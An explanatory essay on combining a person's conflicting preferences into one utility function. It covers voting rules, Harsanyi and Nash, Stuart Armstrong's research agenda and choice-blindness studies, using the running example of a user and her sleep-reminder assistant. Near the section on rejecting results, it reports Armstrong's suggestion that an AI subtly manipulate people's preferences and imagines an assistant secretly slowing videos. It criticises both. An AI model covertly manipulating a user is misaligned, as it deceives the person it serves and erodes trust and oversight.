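### Adding up strengths

Another response to Arrow is to use more information than rankings contain. In an example from Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, three people's preferences about snacks form a cycle under majority rule, but adding up their strength gives a clear winner. Here are his numbers applied to Ana:

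| Part | Sleep | Video | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Fun | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ambition | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 3 |

Sleep wins because the rest part cares much more than the others. Under majority rule, the cycle would remain even if we multiplied the rest part's numbers by a million.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in 1955. Suppose each part has preferences over gambles as well as certain outcomes, and that these obey the usual axioms of rationality. Suppose the same is true of Ana as a whole, and that she is indifferent between two gambles whenever all her parts are. Harsanyi proved that her utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant that makes no difference to her choices:

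U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃

The argument assumes that Ana already has consistent preferences as a whole, which her conflicting instructions put in doubt. It also doesn't determine how much weight each part should get. If we give the fun part ten times the weight of the others, video wins with 25, against 12 for work and 11 for sleep. If we give ambition ten times the weight instead, work beats sleep by 21 to 20. Anyone who adds up preferences, as Armstrong proposes to do with partial preferences, needs some other way to choose the weights.

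Adding up the parts' preferences requires a common scale, which the preferences themselves can't supply. Doubling all the rest part's numbers would change none of its choices, even between gambles, but would double its influence on the total. A common solution is to normalise the scales by giving each part's worst option 0 and its best 1. This removes the differences in scale that decided the result, even though it seems fair. Each part now scores the options 1, 0.5 and 0, and each option is ranked first by one part, second by another and last by the third, so all three tie at 1.5.

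Normalising also makes the result depend on options that nobody will choose. Suppose Ana could also go to an all-night concert, which the fun part values at 20 and the other two parts value at 0. The concert becomes the top of the fun part's scale, so a video falls from 1 to 0.1. Sleep now wins with 1.5, ahead of work at 1.05, the concert at 1 and video at 0.6.

### How many votes does fun get?

Normalised scales give each part the same influence, so the result depends on how many parts are counted. Suppose Ana is choosing between sleep and watching a comedy online with friends. The part of her that wants rest gives sleep 1 and the comedy 0, and the part that wants fun does the reverse, so the options tie. But the part that wants fun could also be counted as two parts, one that wants humour and another that wants company. Each gives the comedy 1, so it wins by two to one. Someone who wanted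 Ana in bed could instead keep fun as one part and divide rest into "energy" and "a clear head". Sleep would then win by two to one, although nothing about Ana had changed.

Dividing the fun part changes the result because normalising stretches each of the new parts to the full range. If the preferences were added up without normalising, the total would stay the same. For example, if the fun part's preference for the comedy had a strength of 1, humour might account for 0.6 of it and company for 0.4.

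The assistant could give humour and company half a vote each, but it would have to know that they were halves of one part, and Ana's behaviour doesn't show whether they are. It could also merge any parts that always agree. Humour and company agree about the comedy but not about a funny film watched alone or a dull party, so they would stay separate. But almost any part might divide in this way if it were tested on enough different choices. Fun, for example, could split into slapstick and satire, each with its own vote.

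### Bargaining and the cost of failing to agree

John Nash, the mathematician, proposed a rule in 1950 that needs no common scale. It looks at how much each party gains compared with what would happen if they failed to agree, and picks the outcome with the highest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are what the two parties get without an agreement. Doubling one party's numbers doubles every product, so the same outcome still has the largest product. *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* considers a similar form of arbitration, in which a group agrees to maximise the product of its members' utilities. It also shows that a group whose votes form no cycle can develop one when lotteries between the options are added. Letting a person's parts vote on a coin toss between sleep and a video might therefore not settle their disagreement.

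Nash's rule depends on what happens if Ana's parts don't agree. Suppose she has two hours to divide between sleep and videos, and each part's utility is the number of hours it gets. If she would otherwise spend both hours scrolling in bed, as in the kind of internal dilemma Kavka described, neither part gets anything without a deal. The product of their gains is then highest when each gets an hour.

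But suppose that without a deal Ana would watch videos for an hour and then lie awake. The fun part gets that hour even if there is no deal, so it does better in the bargain. The rule now maximises s × (v − 1), where s is hours of sleep and v is hours of videos, which gives videos an hour and a half and sleep half an hour. If the alternative were an hour of sleep and no videos, perhaps because the assistant would keep the block on, sleep would get an hour and a half and videos half an hour. The assistant could therefore say it would follow whatever bargain was fair, and still determine the bargain by choosing the default.

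The result of bargaining also depends on how the parts are counted. If humour and company count as separate parts and both benefit from every hour of videos, the product in the first case becomes s × v × v, and videos get 80 minutes instead of 60.

### Can a part exaggerate?

Rules that use more information also give voters more opportunities to mislead. Suppose rest ranks sleep first, then video, then work, while fun ranks video first, then sleep, then work. Under a Borda count, sleep and video tie with three points each. If fun falsely ranks work above sleep, sleep drops to two points and video wins. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when at least three options can win, every voting rule without a dictator or randomness sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting.

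To misreport on purpose, a part would need to know how the votes were counted and what the other parts wanted, and a habit of opening an app can't know either. But a part may come to exaggerate without planning to, because if strong cravings get Ana a video and weak ones don't, whatever produces her cravings might learn to produce stronger ones.

Ana as a whole can mislead the assistant. At 11:30 she might say that she won't be able to sleep anyway, because she knows that argument is the most likely to get the block lifted. She has less reason to mislead it if her parts vote on a bedtime and the median is chosen, since the median stays at midnight whether the fun part asks for 1:30 or 3:00 a.m. This rule resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly each part feels, but for the same reason it can't make an exception for a wedding.

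### Comparing strengths within one person

Weighted sums make sense only if we can compare the strength of different preferences. Arrow thought such comparisons between people were meaningless. Harsanyi relied on what philosophers call extended preferences to make them. An example from Greaves and Lederman is Brandon's preference between being Agnes eating meat and being Agnes eating fish. Greaves and Lederman think some objections to this approach are fatal.

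Preferences should be easier to compare within one person than between people. Ana remembers being both tired and bored, whereas Brandon has never been Agnes. She also weighs one against the other whenever she decides that an episode is worth half an hour's sleep. The brain scans of people choosing between rewards also suggest that such comparisons are possible, since one network appears to track the value of very different options. *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* (Gerasimou, 2019) lists ratings, response times and willingness to pay as possible evidence of a preference's strength. Ana could tell the assistant how much she would pay for an episode at 11:30 and how much she would pay the next morning to have gone to bed on time.

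The two prices may still not be comparable, because Ana names each in a different state, and in each state she may misjudge how much she cares in the other. If she would pay $5 for the episode at night and $8 for the lost sleep in the morning, sleep might matter more to her, or she might only be more careless with money when she is worried about a meeting.

A part can also influence Ana strongly even when satisfying it is worth little to her, as with a powerful craving that brings little pleasure when satisfied. If the assistant weighted the parts by what she does, it would give the craving a large weight, and at 11:30 at night it would recommend what she was about to do anyway. It could instead use her own judgement of what matters, but that judgement is different at nine in the morning and at 11:30 at night.

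## How would Armstrong's proposal build one utility function from partial preferences?

An assistant that weighs Ana's parts by her own judgement has to know which judgement to use. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to solve this kind of problem without giving any one part the final say. In 2019 he published a research agenda for turning a person's contradictory preferences into a single utility function, which he explained in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He numbered the agenda version 0.9 because he expected to change it in response to criticism. He gave the whole approach about a 10% chance of working, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

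### Collecting the pieces

When someone compares two situations, she pictures only a small part of the world. She might imagine going to the cinema with a friend and going alone, and prefer the first. Her mental model contains little more than the film, the friend and herself. Armstrong calls a preference of this kind a partial preference. It compares situations that differ in one respect, and its weight measures how strongly she feels. Ana has one when she pictures the next episode and wishes she were watching it, and another when she pictures tomorrow's meeting and wishes she were rested.

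Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, so Armstrong looks at the comparisons a person makes in her mind. He acknowledges that treating these comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption. His reason for it is that people can act against what they want and can lie about it, but when they lie, they usually know that their words don't match what they are picturing. He also counts some subconscious comparisons, such as a fear of flying that the person would rather not have. But if Ana opens the video app out of habit, without comparing anything, the habit adds nothing to her utility function.

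The AI then has to work out what each comparison is about. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, because it involves connecting symbols in a mind to things in the world. Armstrong wants to solve it by testing what patterns of brain activity predict. A pattern that stands for rabbits should help to predict that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to mention one. If a pattern that supposedly stands for hunger occurs only during sex, the interpretation is wrong. An AI could always find a very complicated pattern that happened to fit the data, so Armstrong would have to limit which patterns it may use.

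At any moment Ana is making few or no comparisons, so the AI has to consider what she would think if someone asked her. Armstrong recognised that a question can create a preference, and that a long series of questions can lead a person to almost any preference. He therefore uses "one-step hypotheticals", brief descriptions of situations that she can imagine without much change to her state of mind. "Would you rather finish the series or be asleep by midnight?" would qualify, but not if it followed a ten-minute talk on sleep and heart disease.

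Even a short question can set off a long chain of reasoning. *Simple and composite partial preferences* asks whether ten firefighters should go into the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, given a 10% chance that all of them will die. An answer probably combines several preferences, for instance about lives and sacred objects, and the AI should separate them. People also misjudge their future tastes. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, someone who wants apples today wrongly believes he will want them tomorrow, when he will want oranges. Such mistakes are a good reason to ask people at different times. For example, at nine in the morning Ana may underestimate how much she will want the next episode.

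Armstrong gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as a world in which plants are conscious, because ordinary concepts may not apply there. He also removes preferences that depend on false beliefs. If Ana watches videos because she wrongly thinks they help her fall asleep, the AI should keep her preference for falling asleep and drop her preference for watching videos. But the proposal doesn't correct people's moral views, so a bigot's utility function would include their bigotry.

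### From comparisons to a scale

The AI can't infer much about other evenings from a wish to see one film with one friend. It therefore groups similar comparisons and extends each group into a ranking of all possible worlds by a single criterion. For example, a fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The grouping can affect the outcome because it determines whether Ana's wish for humour and her wish for company count once or twice.

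Next, the AI scores the criteria on a common scale, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. In the interview, Armstrong gives the best possible outcome on each criterion a score of 1 and the average outcome 0, though he says he found no scaling method with all the properties he wanted. Suppose Ana has only two preferences at 11:30, watching with a weight of 3 and sleeping with a weight of 2. For simplicity, let each preference score 1 if she satisfies it and 0 if she doesn't. Watching then gets a total of 3 and sleeping gets 2, so the utility function ranks watching higher.

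Armstrong found in *Toy model piece #5* that this method can fail with as few as five options. His example uses letters, but it works just as well with Ana's evenings. Suppose she makes these comparisons, each with a weight of 1:

- An early night is better than one episode.
- One episode is better than videos until two.
- An early night is better than videos until two.
- One episode is better than reading the news.
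- One episode is better than tidying the kitchen.

Under the old method, an option gains half a point for every comparison it wins and loses half a point for every one it loses. The early night wins two, for a total of 1. The single episode wins three and loses one, so it also scores 1, although Ana preferred the early night when she compared the two directly. If she named one more chore that she likes less than an episode, the episode would score higher than the early night.

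Armstrong's new method treats each weight as a target for the gap between two options. A preference with weight w sets a target gap of w. The targets often conflict, so the AI chooses the utilities that miss them by the least overall, with more emphasis on the stronger preferences:

minimise Σ w · (w − [U(better) − U(worse)])²

| Option | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Early night | 1 | 0.67 |
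| One episode | 1 | 0 |
| Videos until two | −1 | −0.67 |
| Reading the news | −0.5 | −1 |
| Tidying the kitchen | −0.5 | −1 |

The early night now comes first, as it should. But videos until two have moved above tidying the kitchen, though Ana never compared the two. This happened because her first three preferences set a target of 1 for each of two steps and also for the two steps together, so the method shrank each step to two-thirds but left the gap between an episode and the kitchen unchanged. The assistant could ask Ana about the kitchen, but it can't ask about every pair of options.

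*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the right bin to a cube in the wrong bin with a weight of 20. It prefers the right bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, with a weight of 12 each. Each weight is a target for the gap in utility between two outcomes, and these targets conflict because two gaps of 12 add up to 24 instead of 20. The best fit puts the right bin 10.46 above the floor and the wrong bin 10.46 below it. The robot cares less about eggs, so each of their weights is 3 lower, and the best fit puts the bins 8.60 above and below the floor.

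The robot also dislikes seeing an egg move along a conveyor belt towards the exit, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. Because no preference connects the two groups of situations, the method gives them the same average value. An egg at the start of the belt is therefore worth 2 and an egg on the floor is worth 0, although nothing in the robot's preferences supports that difference. When a reader of *Toy model piece #5* asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong answered that there was no information to tell the groups apart. That justifies having no opinion about how the groups compare, but a utility function must still assign a number to each situation.

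### Preferences about oneself

Armstrong separates preferences about the world from preferences about what kind of person to be. Someone might want humanity to understand black holes, and might separately want to understand them herself. He thinks that preferences of the second kind, which he calls identity preferences, are more fragile, so that a large gain on one shouldn't make up for losing another. By default, he would combine them with a smooth minimum, which has this standard form:

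smoothmin(V₁, V₂) = −(1/λ) · ln(e^(−λV₁) + e^(−λV₂))

When λ is large, the smooth minimum is close to the lower of the two scores. Suppose Ana wants to be a dependable colleague and also to know a lot about film. One way of life scores 10 for dependability and 1 for film knowledge, while another scores 5 on both. The first life has the higher sum, 11 to 10, but the second has the higher smooth minimum when λ = 1, 4.3 to 1.0.

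This would stop an assistant from turning Ana into someone who only works. But somebody has to choose λ, and at 0.04 the first life scores higher again. The protection also depends on how the AI classifies her late nights. It has to preserve some of them if it treats them as part of being a film lover, but if it treats them as an ordinary taste for videos, a large enough gain at work can outweigh the loss of them all.

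### Preferences about preferences

Ana may also wish that she cared less about videos. In Armstrong's scheme, a meta-preference like this changes the weights of the preferences below it. Suppose hers halves the weight of watching, from 3 to 1.5. Sleeping still has a weight of 2, so it now outweighs watching.

This result depends on the size of the reduction. If the meta-preference removes 30% of the weight instead of half, watching keeps a weight of 2.1 and Ana stays up. The result changes at a reduction of one-third, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure a meta-preference that precisely.

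Armstrong accepts that small changes in the weights can have large effects, but he doesn't expect them to make the outcome much worse. His example is someone torn between maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness. A powerful AI that split the weight 45 to 55 would create a very different future from one that split it evenly. But people are rarely sure that their split is exactly even, so if one future is acceptable to them, the other should be too. That seems right for Ana on a single night when her preferences are nearly tied. Over a year, however, weights of 2.1 and 2 would give her no early nights.

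The weighted sum gives such extreme results only if each extra minute of video is worth as much as the last. Armstrong expects compromises to emerge because people usually get less out of each additional amount of something. In AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he mentions adding logarithms as one way to combine values cautiously. Suppose Ana has two hours to divide between v minutes of videos and s minutes of sleep. The AI would then maximise:

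3 ln v + 2 ln s

Each activity gets time in proportion to its weight, so Ana watches for 72 minutes and sleeps for 48. If the meta-preference halves the weight of watching, she watches for 51 minutes. If it reduces the weight by only 30%, she watches for 61. An error of this size in measuring the meta-preference now misallocates ten minutes of her time instead of the whole night. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying, so this is a weighted version of Nash's bargaining rule in which both parts get nothing if they fail to agree.

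In Armstrong's proposal, meta-preferences don't automatically override other preferences. A vague wish to live by some formal code, for example, need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. He arranges meta-preferences in levels, and each can adjust only those below it, so the calculation is sure to end. The sorting robot has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating cubes and eggs alike. This lowers each of the main cube weights by 1 and raises the egg weights by 1. Fitting the utilities again gives about 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs, which removes two-thirds of the original difference. Another meta-preference, that only the bins should matter, eliminates the strange values on the conveyor belt.

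People can also have preferences about the procedure. The robot's weights vary with how someone words the question, so it might want the AI to trust the more variable weights less by subtracting each weight's standard deviation. Suppose Ana wanted this too, and her wish to watch averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 1.2, while her wish to sleep averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights would fall to 1.8 and 1.9, so her wish to sleep would outweigh her wish to watch even though she had no meta-preference about videos. But the AI has to balance her preferred procedure against the default, and the designer decides how much weight the default gets.

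Armstrong defines the whole utility function for a person at a given moment, or over a short period around it. For Ana, the choice of moment may matter more than any other choice. If the AI examines her at nine in the morning, it finds a strong wish for sleep and a strong meta-preference against videos. At 11:30 at night, it may find little of either. Armstrong considers averaging over time, and notes that a short period gives more influence to passing urges while a long one leaves more room for drift and manipulation. Ana's waking day has many more hours without temptation than with it, so an average over the day would probably favour sleep, for much the same reason that counting her mornings did.

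### Why aim for a utility function?

Armstrong knows that people don't have utility functions. He wants to construct utility functions for them because he thinks other kinds of preferences are unstable. If someone's preferences are circular, for example, what she ends up with depends on the order of the offers she gets. Armstrong expects people to come under more pressure to be consistent as they become better able to modify their own minds. He mentions investment bankers who have largely turned themselves into maximisers of expected money. He would rather build a good utility function deliberately than let people drift into one. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between agents or situations than other descriptions of goals.

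One commenter on the agenda was not convinced that a utility function is the right kind of object. Suppose a designer wants a robot that accepts correction, and can score how well a way of making decisions achieves this. The designer would need several awkward translations to turn that score into a utility over states of the world, and each could introduce errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values. For Ana, an early night might be how she keeps a promise to herself, which a score for hours of sleep would not reflect.

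Armstrong answers that a sufficiently complicated utility function can represent almost anything. It can represent a strict moral code, for example, by giving 1 for obeying every rule and 0 for breaking any. But this weakens his argument from stability. A function that rewards setting Ana's block every morning and lifting it every night is also a utility function, and an AI that maximised it would leave her as divided as before. To make her more stable, the function would have to value something lasting, such as being rested. Wentworth's pizza committee also shows that an agent can avoid going in circles without having a utility function.

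Armstrong says that the AI constructs a person's utility function rather than discovering it. Some moral theories claim that a true one exists, but he thinks none offers a workable way to find it. He aims for a result that is adequate, even if it isn't elegant. In *A theory of human values*, he imagines that the philosopher William MacAskill would roughly see why the AI had built the function that way, but wouldn't like how it fitted together.

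The untidiness of Armstrong's proposal is deliberate, because the easiest way to make values consistent is to throw most of them away. Armstrong imagines a version of himself who keeps trying to become more compassionate and comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally gets rid of people because they damage mountains.

### Is there a right answer to check against?

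One reader of the agenda values good conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having any. To extend that preference to all possible worlds, an AI would seemingly have to solve a hard problem in philosophy, and the reader doubted that standard machine learning could do this. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet. He said the problem belonged to the earlier step of grounding symbols, but it is just as hard there. Ana's assistant can mostly ignore the problem because sleep and videos are familiar. The problem matters more for an AI that could create new kinds of minds. Armstrong recommends avoiding futures so strange that people's moral categories break down.

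Another commenter pointed out that the finished utility function exists in the AI's model of a person rather than in the person. On this view, people have preferences only under some description, and once the designers have chosen one, they have no "actual preferences" left to check the result against. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising preferences rather than learning them.

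His reply is consistent, but it leaves him with only a rough test of success, which is whether people would see the outcome as a disaster. That test would rule out an AI that ended all close relationships because they sometimes cause pain, since most people strongly prefer to avoid total loneliness. It is too rough to settle whether Ana should be asleep by midnight.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the proposal has too many hand-designed parts. Researchers once designed the features for image recognition by hand, but much larger models with few such parts eventually did better. When the interviewer raised a similar point, Armstrong replied that engineers can check whether a program has classified an image correctly, so they can find out when their ideas are making it worse, but no data can show them that they have oversimplified someone's values.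 This is a good defence of choosing λ by hand, but it is less convincing for symbol grounding, where Armstrong proposes to test the AI's interpretations by what they predict.

*Some Comments* also warns that people say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. Ana might sincerely tell her assistant never to let her waste an evening, or always to obey her latest instruction. Either rule would give one part of her complete control. The designers could limit how much any one meta-preference can change the weights, but that would also limit useful meta-preferences.

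### When people reject the result

Armstrong expected almost everyone to reject a utility function that an AI presented as theirs, whatever it contained, because people don't like being told what they want. The method can't satisfy this preference, because the preference counts against any function the method produces. He also worried that people want to go on improving morally, and he had no good definition of improvement that distinguished it from random drift.

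One of Armstrong's suggestions is that the AI draft a first version of the utility function and then refine it with people. He adds that if the designers were confident the function was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. A commenter asked why anyone would want that. Armstrong answered that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that someone who is told her true preferences will probably insist that they are slightly different. In a further comment, someone asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the function when they object, and warned that people who found out about the manipulation would trust the AI less.

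Armstrong's view that the AI constructs the utility function counts against manipulating people to accept it. A different λ or time of day would have produced a different function, so Ana's objection is evidence about what she wants, and the AI should take it into account. Her objection might simply be a mistake if the AI had instead discovered a truth about her. The agenda also tries to prevent the AI from influencing the preferences it is learning, and most people would presumably have a strong preference against manipulation. An assistant that had decided Ana wanted sleep could make her videos load slowly after 11 p.m. without telling her. That is close to the danger Kulveit described, in which a capable system changes the balance between someone's parts to get an easier answer.

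### From the agenda to concept extrapolation

In the 2019 interview, Armstrong said contradictory and changeable preferences were relatively easy to deal with. He thought the harder problem was that people have no preferences about situations they have never considered. By 2022 he was working on that problem at the company Aligned AI, under the name concept extrapolation.

The problem arises when features that have always occurred together stop doing so. AXRP describes a test in which pictures of smiling people have "happy" written on them and pictures of unsmiling people have "sad". A program trained on these pictures could be responding to either the faces or the words. If it is then shown a smiling face with "sad" written on it, it should recognise that there are two possible goals and consider both. Ana's assistant could face the same problem if she had always relaxed by watching videos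 and then took up evening walks. It would have to work out whether it had been protecting her videos or her chance to relax.

Armstrong saw this work as including almost all of his earlier ideas. He still wanted to use people's meta-preferences to rule out bizarre extrapolations, such as values that reverse on a certain date for no reason. He left open whether an AI should extend everyday preferences first and then fit them to the meta-preferences, or do the reverse, and he thought experiments would be needed to find out which worked better. He cited legal equality as an encouraging example, because societies developed this fairly clear principle from conflicting feelings about fairness.

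He also argued that getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates is harder than choosing it from the list. For Ana, choosing may be harder. Armstrong's cautious way of combining candidates gives each one something, but he acknowledged that it doesn't really work for values that are exact opposites. Ana's two instructions are opposites, because the block is either on or off. The assistant can compromise only if it considers the rest and entertainment she wants from those instructions.

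Other researchers have worked on related problems. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* accepts that theories of preference are the best models of values so far, but lists problems with them. *On middle grounds for preference statements*, from 2025, looks for statements that people who disagree can all accept, and calls weighted sums restrictive. Ana's parts might both accept "no new series on a work night", for example. But such common ground may not be enough to make a decision, and the assistant still wouldn't know what to do about a series she has already started.

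Developers who train language models on human feedback also produce a single score, but more directly. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* traces their methods to the old idea that a single measure can capture what people want. It warns that training a reward model to predict which answers people prefer is not the same as making the final system behave well. Such a reward model doesn't represent meta-preferences separately, so Ana's wish to care less about videos would affect it only if that wish changed which answers she chose.

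## Should what a person says count as what the person wants?

Most ways of finding out what Ana wants depend on what she says. She tells the assistant to set the block, answers its questions about sleep, and explains at 11:30 why tonight is an exception. But if she has several parts, some may be less able than others to express themselves in words. The part that talks could know little about the others, or could favour wishes that are easy to defend. For almost fifty years, psychologists have tested how well people can report on their own minds. People do worse than most of us would expect, though later experiments suggest that the problem is smaller than the early ones indicated.

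### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

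In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they named a detergent, among other things. Nisbett and Wilson had chosen the pairs to prompt particular answers, in this case "Tide". Learning the pairs doubled the average chance of giving the intended answer, from 10% to 20%. The students said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still recall the pairs.

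Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. They had students read a scene from a novel with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had added to the effect. Students who read the scene without the description predicted almost exactly the same effect. Both groups seem to have relied on the same theory of what makes a scene moving.

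These experiments don't measure how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes. They accept that people are often right when the cause is obvious, as when someone dislikes a stranger who has just hit him.

### Defending choices one didn't make

People can also be wrong about what they chose. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they mentioned afterwards. They did no better when the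 two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped found the explanations for swapped choices just as detailed, confident and emotional as those for genuine ones. Some participants praised features found only in the face they hadn't chosen. Others looked at a solemn face but gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, so their original preference still affected what they said.

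Other experiments extended the finding beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), people tasted jams and smelled teas, and noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 69% of people missed at least one of two reversals in their stated moral opinions, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had first said.

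Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked Swedish voters during an election campaign to rate 12 statements on which the two main coalitions disagreed. For 113 of these voters, the experimenter secretly stuck altered answers over the originals so that the total favoured the other coalition. They corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% of them accepted the false total as their own. Those who called themselves politically engaged were just as likely to miss the changes.

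Hall and colleagues concluded that up to 48% of these voters were open to changing sides. That figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the trick. About 35% did change: 10% switched from firmly supporting one coalition to firmly supporting the other, 19% became undecided, and 6% went from undecided to having a preference. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017).

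*Choice blindness and the non-unitary nature of the human mind* (Johansson, Hall and Gärdenfors, 2011) connects the effect to the idea that the mind isn't a single unit. The effect fits that idea, but someone with one set of preferences and a poor memory for faces would make the same mistakes.

### Noticing and staying silent

A participant who says nothing may still have noticed the swap. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that his interviews with participants ruled out fear of speaking up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this more directly. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards they looked at a sheet of all the pairs and picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. They rarely picked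 unswapped pairs, so they weren't just guessing. Nine of the ten participants who had never objected said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

However, a second group of 23 people, tested with photographs of faces, could identify only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Some people may have missed the other swaps, or noticed them and then forgotten. Vogel's 2024 thesis reports that people fail to spot some false feedback even when told to look for it.

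How often people object also depends on what they think could have gone wrong. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of altered answers after a magic trick on paper and 41% in a second experiment without one, possibly because people know computers malfunction but have never seen answers change on a paper survey. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

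Ana's assistant could create similar conditions unintentionally by summarising her wishes and asking whether it has understood. Suppose its summaries are right 80% of the time. Ana objects to 22% of the wrong ones, the same rate as the Swedish voters, and mistakenly to 2% of the right ones. Her agreement then raises the chance that a summary is right only from 80% to 83%, while an objection raises the chance that it is wrong from 20% to 73%. Her objections are therefore much better evidence than her agreement. If she trusts the assistant as participants trust a competent experimenter, she will also object less often.

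### The self as press secretary

One theory compares the conscious, talking self to a government's press secretary, who has to defend other people's decisions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's similar view of morality, in which rapid automatic reactions produce moral judgements and conscious reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. Supporters can also point to split-brain patients, whose left hemispheres invent explanations for actions that the right hemisphere began.

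The theory explains why people give reasons so fluently for choices they never made. But a press secretary also tries to make the government look good, and participants gained little by explaining why they liked a face or a pair of stockings. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people explain their choices without knowing the causes than that they do it to impress others. A better test of the second idea would be whether people give different reasons to different audiences. For example, Ana might tell her manager that she stayed up because of stress and tell a friend that the series was too good to stop watching.

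Kulveit used this view of the mind to warn that many AI alignment proposals interact only with the part of a person that narrates and rationalises. If that part specialises in keeping track of social rules and popular ideas, an AI that learned from it might learn mostly social norms and whatever helps certain ideas spread. An idea can spread because people enjoy repeating it, even if acting on it does them no good. Ana might tell her assistant that successful people get up at five just because she has heard it so often. More speculatively, Kulveit worried that an AI could amplify such ideas with superhuman skill and start an evolutionary process among them that would be hard to predict.

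Kulveit offered this as a possibility and had no experiments to support it. Learning from behaviour wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, because habits spread too. Ana may be watching her series only because everyone at work was watching it. Removing every social influence from what she says would also be a mistake. If she wants to be alert tomorrow because her colleagues depend on her, that wish is still her own, even though it is social. Kulveit suspected that many individual preferences are mostly preferences for wanting what other people would find acceptable, in which case removing social influence may leave little.

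### Ratings and written instructions

Common methods of training AI systems rely heavily on the part of a person that talks. Written instructions come directly from it. A rating is technically a choice, but the rater only compares two pieces of text and isn't affected by the result.

Wu tested choice blindness on this kind of work. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

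Wu takes this as evidence that the preferences used in training depend on how researchers elicit them. But the swaps came after participants had chosen, when an ordinary training pipeline would already have recorded their original choices. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against raters' explanations than against their ratings. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, which is a more worrying result for the ratings.

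In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review evidence that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. They also analysed two datasets of human ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any group of raters would change some close verdicts, but they also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, and averaging over more people doesn't remove that kind of error.

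They list several signs of a genuine preference. It is stable over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits with her related attitudes. These signs would help an assistant ignore a passing remark, but they don't settle Ana's case. She wants the block every morning and wants it gone on most nights, however the assistant words the question, so both wishes look stable. The night-time wish better predicts whether she watches, but that may be only because it comes last.

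### What people do know about themselves

A person can know what she wants without knowing why. Nisbett and Wilson drew their conclusions about causes, and accepted that people know more about their own emotions, evaluations and plans than observers do. A shopper who was wrong about why she preferred the right-hand stockings could still have been right that she preferred them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use the stocking study to discredit introspection are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

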